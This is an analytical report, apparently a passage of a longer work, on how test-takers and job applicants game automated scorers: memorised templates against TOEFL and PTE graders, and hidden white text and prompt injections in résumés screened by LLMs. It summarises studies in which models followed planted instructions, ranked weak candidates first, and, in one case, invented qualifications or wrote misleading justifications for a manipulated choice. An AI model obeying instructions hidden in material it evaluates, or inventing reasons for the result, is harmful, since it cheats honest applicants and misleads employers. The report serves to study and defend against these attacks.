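Unlike the GRE, the TOEFL at the time averaged e-rater's score with a human reader's, so an inflated machine score could raise a candidate's result. In TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes*, a tutor calculates the most that memorised text could have added without triggering another reading. ETS called in another reader only if the two scores differed by at least 1.5 points out of 5, and a gap just below that is worth almost 9 points on the 30-point writing scale. Averaging with the human score halves the gain, and using memorised text in only one of the two essays halves it again, to about 2.25 points. The tutor does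 not show that any student gained that much.

The same tutor explains that teachers have students learn five or six opening sentences with a gap for the topic, such as one claiming that something "can improve our overall physical condition", and a general remark to follow each. Two such pairs make up 15 or 20% of the essay, so that much is in perfect English before the student has thought about the question.

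### Templates in the Pearson Test of English

Some candidates memorise a template, which is a nearly complete essay with gaps for words from the question. Templates make it easier to cheat on a test with a large question bank. If a test had 200 possible questions, a candidate would have to memorise 50,000 words to have a 250-word essay ready for each, but one 250-word template might work for most of them.

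Templates are a particular problem for the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE Academic), which universities use for admission and Australia uses for permanent residency. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in the Pearson report *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, call memorised responses by far the most common way candidates try to game the test. Candidates use them in speaking tasks too. With one template for describing an image, they say they can see "colours, shapes, and numbers" and then list some, in some cases using colours they chose before seeing the picture.

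Since the test began in 2009, Pearson's software has given zero to answers that are completely off topic. Later templates got round this by including enough of the question to seem relevant. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* that Pearson's human raters have trouble with templates too, often giving one the benefit of the doubt until they have seen almost the same words several times.

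In 2022 Pearson began to detect templates automatically. Its software compares each response with a collection of known templates and calculates a "gaming score" from 0 to 1, based on how much of the text matches and how much original content remains. A response with a gaming score above a set threshold got a mark of zero. The version that Samant and colleagues describe uses a random forest, as ETS's BABEL detector does. In their test on 106 essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 that raters considered heavily templated and none of the other 51.

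Pearson wanted few false alarms and seems to have achieved this. Hughes and Clesham had two people judge 2,000 essays independently. The two agreed on 1,530, and the software flagged only 16 essays that both had cleared. Pearson re-examined the 16, found template text in all of them and concluded that none was a true error. But the reviewers were looking for reasons to justify the software's flags, so 16 is the safer count of false alarms.

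The disagreements explain why Pearson later brought in more human readers. If two experts disagree about almost a quarter of essays, software trained on their judgements can safely penalise only the clearest cases. Candidates who mixed a moderate amount of template with their own writing could stay below the threshold for a penalty. In 2024 Hughes and Clesham announced that people would also score the content of two speaking tasks, and would see a label showing how much evidence of gaming the software had found.

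Pearson (2025) announced a broader change to PTE Academic from 7 August 2025, with human experts working alongside the AI "to better detect copied or unoriginal responses". According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, both a person and the software now score content in seven of the 22 question types, including the essay. If their scores differ, a second person decides. Software alone still scores pronunciation and fluency. The TOEFL, by contrast, has moved away from using human readers to score the content of essays.

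Neither Pearson paper reports how many points a template was worth before 2022, and Hughes and Clesham describe the image template as not particularly high-scoring. There is also no good estimate of how many candidates use templates. In one of Pearson's labelling exercises, the first rater found templates in 2,859 of 4,000 essays, but Samant and colleagues do not explain how Pearson chose those essays. If Pearson chose suspicious ones, the share among all essays could be far lower.

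### How coaching spreads a trick

Working out Edgenuity's grading took a revealed answer key and some thought, but anyone who heard about the trick could use it at once. Similarly, once one person has written a template and found that it scores well, thousands of others can learn it in an afternoon and use it on the same program, which lets coaches sell templates.

Kim (2021), in *Prepping for the TOEFL iBT Writing test, Gangnam style*, interviewed four Korean students about hagwons, private cram schools where teachers give students templates to memorize. According to TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style*, the templates were 300 or 350 words long, and students added 20 or 30 words of their own. Zou, Zheng and Wang (2025), in *A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation*, interviewed ten Chinese candidates for the PTE, half of whom had taken preparation classes. These five received template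 answers and past questions, and they thought the classes improved their scores more than their English.

With so few interviews, these studies can describe how coaching works but not how common it is or how much it raises scores. Knoch, Huisman and colleagues came closer to measuring gains in *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices* (2020), for which they interviewed 60 people who had taken the PTE more than once. Significant improvements were most common in speaking, where some of the strategies had nothing to do with language ability. But the candidates had also practised in legitimate ways, and the study can't separate the effects of that practice from those of the other strategies.

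Hughes and Clesham report that coaches, acting on mistaken assumptions about the software, have told candidates to imitate a British accent, speak like a robot or fill every silence with repeated phrases. Some of this advice may lower scores, so a trick's popularity is poor evidence that it works, particularly when the people promoting it also sell lessons.

Access to the scoring engine makes it easier to find out what raises a score. The tutor at TOEFL Resources writes that ETS licensed e-rater to KMF, a Chinese test preparation site, which let students there try out different ways of writing at very low cost. ETS had a legitimate reason to offer practice, since candidates who know the format are less likely to lose marks. But students can also use the practice to submit many versions of the same essay and compare the scores.

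Coaching can be detected because it leads thousands of people to write the same sentences. A single reader wouldn't see enough essays to spot them, but Pearson finds new templates by looking for passages shared across large numbers of responses. It also searches preparation sites and social media.

After Pearson released its first template detector, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues doubted that candidates had given up templates. When they looked at recent responses and online forums, they found that candidates had switched to new templates and that influencers were telling people the algorithm had changed. Each new version of the detector flagged more responses at first, then fewer as influencers updated their advice. Samant and colleagues withhold the percentages and dates, so the size and speed of these changes are unclear.

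According to Pearson, coaches increasingly warn in online videos that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that candidates must write about the question and avoid errors in the parts they add. If candidates follow this advice, some of the effort that went into gaming will go into learning English. That would be improvement in the sense Miller and colleagues use. The evidence so far is only Pearson's impression of what coaches are saying.

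Coaching for essays is older than automated scoring. Perelman cites a 1983 account of a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Human readers noticed immediately. Perelman worries that a machine would give such essays high scores, and that teachers would then have to teach long words and padding. He also considers this unfair to poorer students, who are more likely to believe the official advice that critical thinking matters most, while richer students pay someone to tell them what the software counts.

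### LLM graders

The developer of an LLM grader typically gives the model the question, a rubric describing what each score requires, and the student's answer, all as text. The model then produces a score, often with an explanation. Unlike with e-rater, nobody has to assign a weight to essay length or rare words, though either could still influence the score.

Some systems combine the two approaches. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) evaluates a grader for a test that asks students how they would handle difficult situations at work or in their studies. LLMs from OpenAI's GPT-5 family judge whether an answer shows particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression turns those judgements into a score from 1 to 5. The test is meant to measure skills such as teamwork, so spelling and style should not count.

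Walsh and Ivan took 545 real answers from 318 students, altered each one in several ways and had the system score them again.

| Change to the answers | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Add a summary of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |

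Repetition, the most successful trick against e-rater in 2001, lowered the average score by 0.29 points. Improvements in technology since 2001 don't fully explain this. Walsh and Ivan cite an experiment by Ravindran and Choi in which repetition raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale, even though the scorer used a transformer, the type of neural network on which LLMs are built. In Walsh and Ivan's own test, padding answers with a summary of the scenario made them 77% longer but left the average score practically unchanged. The grader heavily penalised answers paired with the wrong questions.

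The system also tolerated very bad spelling. Randomly changing 30% of the characters, enough to make a sentence barely legible, lowered the average score only to 2.98. Changing 50% lowered it to 1.70. This tolerance was intentional, but an English test would need a stricter grader.

The stock sentence was the only addition that clearly raised scores, by 0.17 points. Unlike ordinary padding, it is relevant, because a student who promises to be respectful is claiming one of the behaviours the test assesses. An inexperienced human reader might give credit for it too. This suggests that the most promising way to game an LLM grader is to claim the qualities in its rubric without demonstrating them. The gain was small, but Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence, and a coach with access to the grader could try hundreds. They acknowledge that combinations of phrases need more study.

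These results have other limitations. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, the company that built the grader. The answers averaged only 54 words, and the test is mainly for practice and feedback, so a 500-word essay in an admissions exam might give a different result. The researchers also made all the changes themselves, using mechanical alterations, so the experiment didn't test the grader against students trying to beat it.

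LLM graders are also open to instruction injection, in which an answer includes an instruction to the grader, such as a request for full marks. An older scorer would only count the request's words and check its grammar. A request typed into a plain answer box is usually visible to anyone who reads the answer, but an uploaded document could contain it as hidden text. Walsh and Ivan did not test answers with instructions in them, and their results on padding are a poor guide here, because a model that gives no credit for an irrelevant sentence may still follow an instruction.

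## How résumé screening software reads a file, and what hidden text does to the ranking

The effect of hidden text in a résumé depends on how the employer's software handles the file. Suppose a woman with three years of help desk experience applies for a job in IT support. At the bottom of her résumé, she adds in white text the name of Azure, a cloud service she has never used, and an instruction for any AI to recommend her.

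### From the file to the recruiter

A PDF consists mostly of instructions for which characters to draw on a page, where to draw them, and in what font, size and colour. The tracking system first extracts the text by copying the characters and discarding most of the rest, so white letters come out the same as black ones. Text outside the page or behind something else can come out too, according to Zhang and colleagues.

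Extraction is somewhat unpredictable. Dartmouth warns that some programs take in hidden text, some expose it and others break it. Programs also miss things that people see. Syracuse University's *8 resume hacks that will get you noticed by applicant tracking systems* (2025) tells students that tracking systems skip images, so an Adobe logo used to show a skill won't count. Software that worked from a picture of the page would have the opposite problem and miss the white text.

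Next, a parser sorts the text into fields such as employers, dates and skills. "Azure" goes under skills, but no field suits the sentence addressed to an AI, so the parser may drop it or leave it in a block of unsorted text. This seems to explain the finding by Zhang and colleagues, reported by Barach, that fake qualifications can work more reliably than instructions.

Hidden text in a résumé doesn't change an applicant's answers on the application form. Rumage (2025), in *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, describes "knockout questions", which let a recruiter who needs a Spanish speaker automatically reject anyone who says they don't know Spanish. An applicant can still lie when answering.

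Older tracking systems then use Boolean keyword searches to find résumés that contain a given combination of words, such as "Azure" and "Windows". The hidden word puts the help desk worker's résumé in results where it wouldn't otherwise appear. If she had already listed Azure in visible text, a hidden copy would add nothing to a yes-or-no search, although it might help with a program that counts how often a word occurs. Her sentence to the AI is useless at this step because a keyword search doesn't follow instructions.

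Newer systems use an LLM. In Ashby, one of the products that Rumage describes, recruiters write the criteria for a job and the model looks for evidence of each. For example, it can infer communication skills from an applicant's experience leading meetings. It also explains its scores. In these systems, the effect of the hidden text depends on what the software passes to the model. If the model receives only the parsed fields, they will probably include "Azure" but not the sentence. If the software adds the full text to the employer's instructions, the model receives both and may follow the sentence.

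Finally, a recruiter may look at the application and notice the hidden text. White text is invisible in the original PDF, but many systems also display the extracted text, where it appears in full. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found an instruction to ChatGPT at the bottom of an engineer's résumé because he had turned all the text black for review, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times.

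The recruiter may also read only what the LLM writes about each applicant. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) tested how hidden text affects an LLM's recommendation. He gave the CVs of three invented candidates for a data science job in Mannheim to two versions of Qwen 3 30B, an open model from Alibaba. Both chose a woman with a doctorate in computational linguistics. He then hid an instruction in the CV of the weakest candidate, a man whose only experience was as a supermarket cashier, and both versions recommended that candidate instead.

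The standard version credited the cashier with Python experience that his CV didn't mention, which a recruiter could discover by checking. The other version, which reasons in writing before it answers, instead recommended him as a native German speaker who would fit in easily, and dismissed the first woman's research as narrow. A recruiter would find this harder to refute because he really was a native German speaker. When Wirth made the hidden instruction longer and less logical, the reasoning version revealed the manipulation by describing the cashier's basic skills as "reframed as" something better. Wirth tried only a few prompts on one family of models, so his test shows that hidden text can have these effects but doesn't measure how often it does.

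### From white keywords to orders for an AI

Job applicants were hiding white text in résumés before LLM screening. The earliest résumés that Zhang and colleagues studied date from the second half of 2019, and the hidden text in them was mostly skills, experience and job-related wording, presumably for keyword matchers. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, *I Had To Reject The Application* (Ogolini, 2022) described "white wording" as a trick that was going round Twitter again. Rumage writes that it spread on TikTok in 2024, after a creator said that pasting the job description into her résumé in small white type had worked.

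In 2025, the popular form of hidden résumé text changed from a list of keywords to an instruction addressed to ChatGPT, still in white type. A few applicants tried more elaborate hiding places, and The Star reports that one put over 120 lines of code inside the data of a headshot. Hidden keyword lists are not obsolete, because an LLM may treat the listed skills as real.

Recruiters and hiring software companies disagree about whether hidden text works. In *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto said he could not think of "one legitimate ATS system" that hidden prompts would fool. He told Rumage that very few companies paste résumés into ChatGPT and ask whether the candidate is good, as the viral prompts assume. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring platform Greenhouse, was less confident, telling Dodds that companies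 with badly programmed AI tools undoubtedly risk being fooled.

Two people at the staffing company ManpowerGroup have assessed hidden text differently. *Job seekers are using tricks like the 'white font' hack* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, the company's chief innovation officer, as saying that white keywords work but might account for only 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés. In October 2025 Max Leaming, its head of data science, told Dodds that the odds of success had been "okay" two years earlier but were now "incredibly slim". Even so, The Star reports that the company discovered some prompts only after they had got through, including an instruction to always rank someone named Adrian first.

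Some of this disagreement arises because Chamorro-Premuzic was talking about keywords and Leaming about current AI systems. "Working" can also mean getting a higher rank, an interview or a job. Dartmouth mentions controlled tests in which added keywords raised a résumé's rank, sometimes by ten places or more, but notes that a higher rank is not the same as getting hired. In 2023, Schneier doubted that white text would get many people a job, since somebody would eventually notice that they lacked the skills.

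The rest of the disagreement is hard to settle from interviews, because people who run screening systems know only about the hidden text they caught and have good reason to discourage the trick.

Applicants' own accounts have the opposite bias. One recent graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé, then six from about 30 after adding a hidden prompt. If the prompt had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries. But many people tried the trick after it went viral, and a reporter looking for success stories will find people who got more interviews by luck. The graduate may also have applied for different jobs the second time, or at a better time of year.

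Another applicant in the same article, the technology consultant Fame Razak, received five interview invitations within days of adding his prompt, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding it. The applicant Taylor caught did not get the job, although Taylor said that some managers considered the trick a stroke of genius. Another recruiter, Natalie Park, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidate each time.

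### One added sentence among ten résumés

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment to measure how adding a sentence to a résumé affects its rank. They gave an LLM ten synthetic résumés and a real advert for an IT support specialist with at least five years' experience, and asked it to rank the résumés from 1 to 10. They then added a sentence to one résumé and had the model rank all ten again.

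The experiment used two sentences. The descriptive one called the candidate exceptionally well qualified, and the instructive one told the model to treat the candidate as superior to all the others whatever the résumé contained. Neither mentioned a new qualification. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each test ran for 100 rounds, with the résumés randomly reordered each round and the sentence placed near the top or bottom of the candidate's résumé.

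In one set of tests, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In another, half had ten years and half had five. The table shows how many places the altered résumé rose on average and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which it rose.

| Altered résumé | Sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | Descriptive | 4.2 (86%) | 0.6 (7%) |
| One of ten equals | Instructive | 4.1 (85%) | 2.4 (60%) |
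| Ten years, mixed pool | Descriptive | 1.5 (59%) | 0.1 (14%) |
| Ten years, mixed pool | Instructive | 2.0 (79%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Five years, mixed pool | Descriptive | 3.0 (41%) | 0.0 (7%) |
| Five years, mixed pool | Instructive | 6.5 (93%) | 2.6 (46%) |

A gain of about four places is close to the maximum. The average starting place among ten equal candidates is 5.5, so a résumé that came first every time would gain only 4.5 places on average. It would also rise in only 90% of rounds, because it would already be first in the other 10%. DeepSeek's figures are close to both limits, which means either sentence was nearly enough to put a résumé first among equal candidates.

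GPT-4o-mini often followed the order, but the compliment probably had little effect. The model's two figures for the compliment among equal résumés are hard to reconcile. If the résumé rose in only 7.4% of rounds, those rises would have to average more than eight places out of a possible nine to produce an average gain of 0.638 places.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality, and that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. This fits the results for the descriptive sentence but understates the instructive sentence's effect on DeepSeek. If the model normally puts the five candidates with ten years' experience in the top five places, their average place is 3 and they can gain at most two places on average. They gained 1.964. The candidates with five years' experience would start at 8 on average, and their gain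 of 6.5 places would put them between first and second, regularly ahead of the more experienced candidates.

Even GPT-4o-mini, which raised the less experienced candidates in fewer than half the rounds, must have moved them up nearly six places on average when it did. A jump that large usually takes a candidate from the bottom half past several better-qualified rivals.

All ten résumés were in the same prompt, so an instruction in one could affect how the model treated the other nine. An instruction to prefer one candidate over the rest might have less effect if an employer's software scores each résumé separately.

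### When everybody adds the sentence

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés at once. Among equal candidates, the average gain with DeepSeek shrank steadily as more résumés contained the sentence, and the success rate approached zero once about 80% did. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern for the instructive sentence. In the mixed pools, where only candidates with the same amount of experience used the sentence, the gains also shrank as more of them used it.

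A simple example explains most of this. Ten equally good applicants compete for one job, and the software places everyone who uses the sentence above everyone who doesn't, in random order within each group. One applicant who uses it alone always comes first. If five use it, they share the top five places, and each has a one in five chance of coming first. If all ten use it, each has a one in ten chance, exactly as if nobody had. In general, when k applicants use the sentence, each of them gains

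(10 − k) / 2

places on average, which is 4.5 for one applicant, 2.5 for five and nothing for ten.

Despite the collapse, an individual applicant still has a reason to add the sentence. If nine applicants use it and the tenth doesn't, the tenth comes last. All ten would be just as well off if nobody used it as if everyone did. Honest applicants in a pool where some others cheat lose the most.

Baxi and colleagues measured a steeper decline than the formula predicts. With eight users, the formula still gives each an average gain of one place, with about two thirds of them rising, but the measured success rate was close to zero. Perhaps the model gives the sentence less weight when it appears in most of the résumés. Employers can't count on this protection, because most estimates of the share of résumés containing hidden text are between 1% and 10%, and at those levels the trick keeps most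 of its effect.

### Four kinds of hidden text

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared fake qualifications with instructions in a broader experiment, reported in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*. They collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job adverts, matched candidates to suitable jobs and drew 150 pairs for testing. The models graded each candidate as a strong match, a potential match or no match, and an attack counted as successful if it raised the grade.

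The researchers tested four kinds of text: an instruction to treat the candidate as a strong match, a list of keywords from the advert, an invented job that met the advert's requirements, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed those requirements. They tried each kind at the start and end of the "About" section, in fields such as the candidate's name or current job, and at the end of the résumé. The table gives success rates for some of the models, averaged over these four positions.

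| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |

For most models, keywords in white text were the least effective and the false notice was the most effective. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the instruction was a single sentence, while the notice repeated its claim in many forms and also demanded the top grade. The notice may have succeeded partly because of its length or the instructions it contained.

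The position of the text mattered less. Text in the name or job fields worked best for about half the models, and text at the end of the résumé worked best for another third. The result for fields weakens the idea that parsing protects an employer, because a parser can pass on an instruction that the applicant puts in a field.

More reasoning made GPT-5 Mini far better at resisting the added text. With minimal reasoning, it raised the grade in over 90% of cases whatever the text, even when it was only a list of keywords. Because the result was so uniform, harmless text might have raised the grades too. Models also differed in how many candidates' grades an attack could raise. One version of DeepSeek gave 34% of unaltered candidates the top grade, and those grades could not rise, so the attack's success rate could hardly have exceeded 66%.

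Three people with experience of technical hiring independently assessed 61 pairs to check the grades against human judgement. All three gave the same grade to only 20 pairs, 19 of them "no match". The models agreed with the humans on these clear rejections about 95% of the time when the profiles were unaltered, but promoted 42% of the candidates when the researchers added hidden text. The sample is small, but it is the study's best evidence that the tricks help people whom a recruiter would turn down, since the humans disagreed on most pairs.

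Mu and colleagues also tested two defences. One added a line to the prompt telling the model to reject any candidate who tries to cheat. The other gave the model extra training on 10,000 general examples that contained a stray instruction, which taught it to point out the instruction instead of following it. Averaged over the four positions, attacks succeeded 42% of the time without a defence, 32% with the extra line, 27% with the training and 16% with both.

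Both defences also harmed honest candidates. Without them, the model accepted 46.2% of unaltered profiles as strong or potential matches. It accepted 33.7% with the extra line, 35.9% with the training and 26.8% with both. An employer that used both would lose about two fifths of the honest candidates it would otherwise have considered, which is a large loss given how few applicants use the trick.

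### Do newer models still fall for it?

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four newer open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They hid three kinds of request in synthetic résumés for 14 jobs: an instruction to shortlist the candidate, a claim that the company had waived the requirements the candidate didn't meet, and a suggestion to accept related experience instead.

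Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied with requests in the résumé. Roy and colleagues put the risk at about 96%, falling to below 6% if the software clearly separates the résumé from its own instructions, but the lower figure doesn't hold for every model and method. GPT-OSS-120B complied with none of the requests once the prompt warned that résumés are not a source of instructions. Nemotron still complied despite a similar warning and a marker between all the words of the résumé.

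This test also weakens Peditto's argument that hidden prompts fail because real systems check specific criteria. The models in Roy and colleagues' test had to check whether each candidate met the mandatory requirements, and one of the hidden requests was to mark every requirement as met.

A recruiter who reads the model's reasons may not notice that an improper request changed its decision. Roy and colleagues examined 93 decisions that had changed in response to such requests, some from applicants and some from users inside the company. In all 93, the model's justification contained a new error or contradiction. In one, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" and supplied a supporting explanation.

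A higher score might not change who gets an interview. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave a suitable résumé an average of 72.0 out of 100, and 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. When they asked it for a simple decision instead, it shortlisted both versions every time. An applicant who restored the missing qualifications in white text would have gained about 12 points, but would have been shortlisted without them. Those points could still affect who gets an interview at a company that interviews only the few highest-scoring applicants.

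None of these experiments shows how a commercial tracking system would respond. Baxi and colleagues supplied their résumés as plain text, and Mu and colleagues apparently added the hidden words directly to the text of the profiles, so neither study tested whether hidden words survive extraction from a PDF. The experiments also didn't test the strongest commercial models of late 2026, or hidden text refined by trial and error, which a determined applicant might use.

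These studies also measure only the model's output, not whom employers choose to interview. To find out whether hidden text gets people hired, researchers would have to send employers pairs of applications that are identical except for the hidden text. Economists have used similar experiments for decades to measure discrimination in hiring.

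## How many applicants hide text in résumés

About one résumé in a hundred contains hidden text, and about one in 1,400 contains a hidden instruction to an AI. Both estimates come from a May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues of résumés held by the recruiting software company hireEZ. It is the first large study of the practice, but news reports have misdescribed its main result, and two of its claims are doubtful.

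### What the hireEZ study counted

The study uses two sets of résumés, both stripped of names and contact details. The recent set is a sample of about 5,000 résumés a month from hireEZ's applicant-matching product. The longer set comes from several applicant tracking systems and goes back to 2019. The researchers ran every file through a detector that looks for text too small or faint to see, then uses an LLM to judge whether the text seems meant to influence screening.

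| | Recent set | Longer set |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Share of flagged files with an instruction | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Files with an instruction | about 94 (0.11%) | about 45 (0.04%) |

The last row is the number of flagged files multiplied by the share that contained an instruction. In total, about 139 of 196,682 résumés contained an instruction to an AI.

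In the other flagged files, over 90% of the total, the hidden text was only data such as keywords or experience. Lists of skills were the most common. Some applicants hid made-up work experience, a certificate, or requirements copied word for word from a job advert.

*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University press release, said that at least 1% of résumés "contained hidden instructions designed to trick the AI system". *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools* (Nordqvist, 2026) repeated this. The claim overstates the number of hidden instructions roughly fifteenfold, and "hidden text" would describe the 1% better. The mistake is easy to make because Zhang and colleagues call everything they counted "prompt injection", including keywords hidden in 2019, when employers' software was unlikely to include an LLM. They count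 such keywords because they are relevant to hiring and deliberately concealed.

Applicants who wrote instructions did not use very sophisticated methods. About 60% combined several techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions and then what to conclude. Another 28% made a simple request like "Hire Me". Zhang and colleagues found none of the computer-generated strings of apparent gibberish that security researchers use to manipulate a particular model.

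Instructions made up a larger share of the hidden text in the recent set than in the longer one, which Zhang and colleagues see as a sign of potential growth. The evidence is weak because the longer set includes several years before ChatGPT, when applicants had little reason to address an AI.

### Is 1% a lower bound?

Zhang and colleagues describe their 1% as a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some hidden text. But the detector also wrongly flagged some files. To estimate both kinds of error, they ran a second detector on 62,029 résumés from the recent set. This one compares the text extracted from a résumé with a picture of the page. They then checked some of the results by hand.

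| Flagged by | Files | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

If the samples are typical, the main detector was right about all 517 files in the first row and 60% of the 276 in the second, or about 683 of the 793 files it flagged, a precision of 86.1%. At the same precision, about 1,750 of the 2,030 files in the full study would be correctly flagged, or 0.89% of all the résumés. The precision might differ in the longer set, which the researchers did not check this way.

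The main detector also missed 41 files that the second one caught, fewer than its roughly 110 false alarms. Correcting for both gives about 724 real cases, or 1.17% of the 62,029 résumés, compared with the 1.28% that the main detector flagged.

The true figure could still be above 1% if both detectors missed some files with hidden text. The researchers found none in their sample of 100 from a pool of 61,151. But if 3% of the pool contained hidden text, a random sample of that size would include no cases about one time in twenty. That 3% would be over 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the two detectors found between them. So 1% is a reasonable estimate, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

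Some confirmed cases may be accidental. Tianlong Chen, a co-author who was hireEZ's chief AI scientist when the company collected the data, told Kingery that some people may have unknowingly used templates that already contained hidden text.

### A peak in 2024

The longer set shows no lasting increase in hidden text, although the paper's abstract says its prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. Between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in that set contained hidden text in each half-year from late 2019 to late 2023. The rate jumped to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025, back within the earlier range. In the recent set, it fell from around 1.5% to around 1.0%.

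The number of files with hidden text grew in the recent set because hireEZ was handling many more résumés. Kingery is presumably referring to this growth in saying that numbers "rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025. If the rate fell by a third over the same period, a sevenfold rise would require about ten times as many résumés. The increase matters to a company that has to deal with the files, but it doesn't show that applicants became more likely to hide text.

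Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 2024 peak followed growing publicity about prompt injection, including the trouble with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. The white-text trick that spread on TikTok that year seems a better explanation, because it used job-related wording rather than instructions, as did most of the hidden text in the study. The researchers suspect that the later decline happened because applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the practice.

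Recruiters, companies and candidates told the New York Times that the use of hidden prompts grew quickly in 2025, The Star reports. The hireEZ rate was falling at the time, but both accounts could be true. Zhang and colleagues plot a single trend for all hidden text, so a larger fall in hidden keywords could mask a rise in hidden instructions.

### Differences between groups

Hidden text turned up in every large group of applicants, and the rates mostly differed little between groups. In the recent set, the rate was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with a bachelor's. It was 0.56% for people with a PhD, but that figure is based on only seven résumés with hidden text. The PhD rate in the longer set was similar and is based on only five. Applicants with 15 to 20 years' experience had the highest rate in the recent set, 1.40%, based on 48 résumés with hidden text. Rates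 varied less with experience in the longer set.

Entry-level and executive applicants hid text at above-average rates in both sets, and managers had the lowest rates. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that entry-level applicants do it because of competition and executives because the stakes are high, while managers can rely on an established record. Rates were also somewhat higher in Asia and Europe than in North America.

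Technology, information and media had far more flagged résumés than any other industry (279 in the recent set and 180 in the longer one), mainly because so many applicants work in it. Its rates of about 1.26% and 1.04% were close to average. Real estate and entertainment had higher rates, but no more than 13 flagged résumés each. Among job functions, marketing and project management had above-average rates in both sets.

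The detector's errors make small differences hard to interpret. If 14% of flagged files are false alarms, they account for about 0.17 percentage points of the 1.19% rate in the recent set, nearly as much as the 0.19-point gap between master's and bachelor's graduates. Many of the false alarms came from decorative text and template leftovers, which are probably more common in some fields than in others. This might help explain the high rates in arts and design, although those rates are also based on few résumés.

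### Why other figures are higher

Greenhouse, whose hiring platform handles about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. It told Dodds that the rate was higher for jobs in technology, cryptocurrency and cybersecurity. This agrees well with the hireEZ study, though Greenhouse's "resume hacks" may not match what Zhang and colleagues counted.

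The staffing company ManpowerGroup reports a much higher figure. It detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star. Max Leaming, its head of data science, told Dodds that the 10% applies to résumés scanned by a new system called Sophie, and that the share of all résumés is probably a "single digit percentage".

A broader definition could explain part of the gap. ManpowerGroup counts hidden text, which might include harmless leftovers that the LLM in hireEZ's detector would filter out. But the detector's first stage, which checks only whether text is visible, flagged only about 2% of résumés. Counting all of those would double the hireEZ figure, which is well short of the tenfold gap. ManpowerGroup may use looser rules or receive different résumés. Leaming also mentioned that recruiters or résumé-sending services might add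 the text themselves, and one service that did this for all its clients could affect thousands of files.

The highest figure comes from a survey of applicants in Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), in which 41% of 1,200 US job seekers admitted to using prompt injections and 52% of the others said they were considering it. The tactic was most common in IT (65%) and in banking or finance (54%), according to *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’* (Paoli, 2025).

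The survey figure should be higher than the scan figure, because the survey counts people who have ever hidden text, while the scan counts individual files. But that difference seems unlikely to explain a 41-fold gap. If 41% of applicants have used hidden text, and they send as many applications as everyone else, they would have to include it in only about one of every 40 résumés they send for 1% of all résumés to contain it. Someone who has added white text to a résumé will probably keep using the same file, so their rate should be much higher than that.

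More likely, many respondents understood the question broadly. The press release describes prompt injections as "hidden text designed to bypass AI filters", but three quarters of the job seekers used AI in their search, and some may have counted the prompts they typed into ChatGPT to tailor a résumé. Similarly, over a third said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in video interviews, which could include blurring an untidy room.

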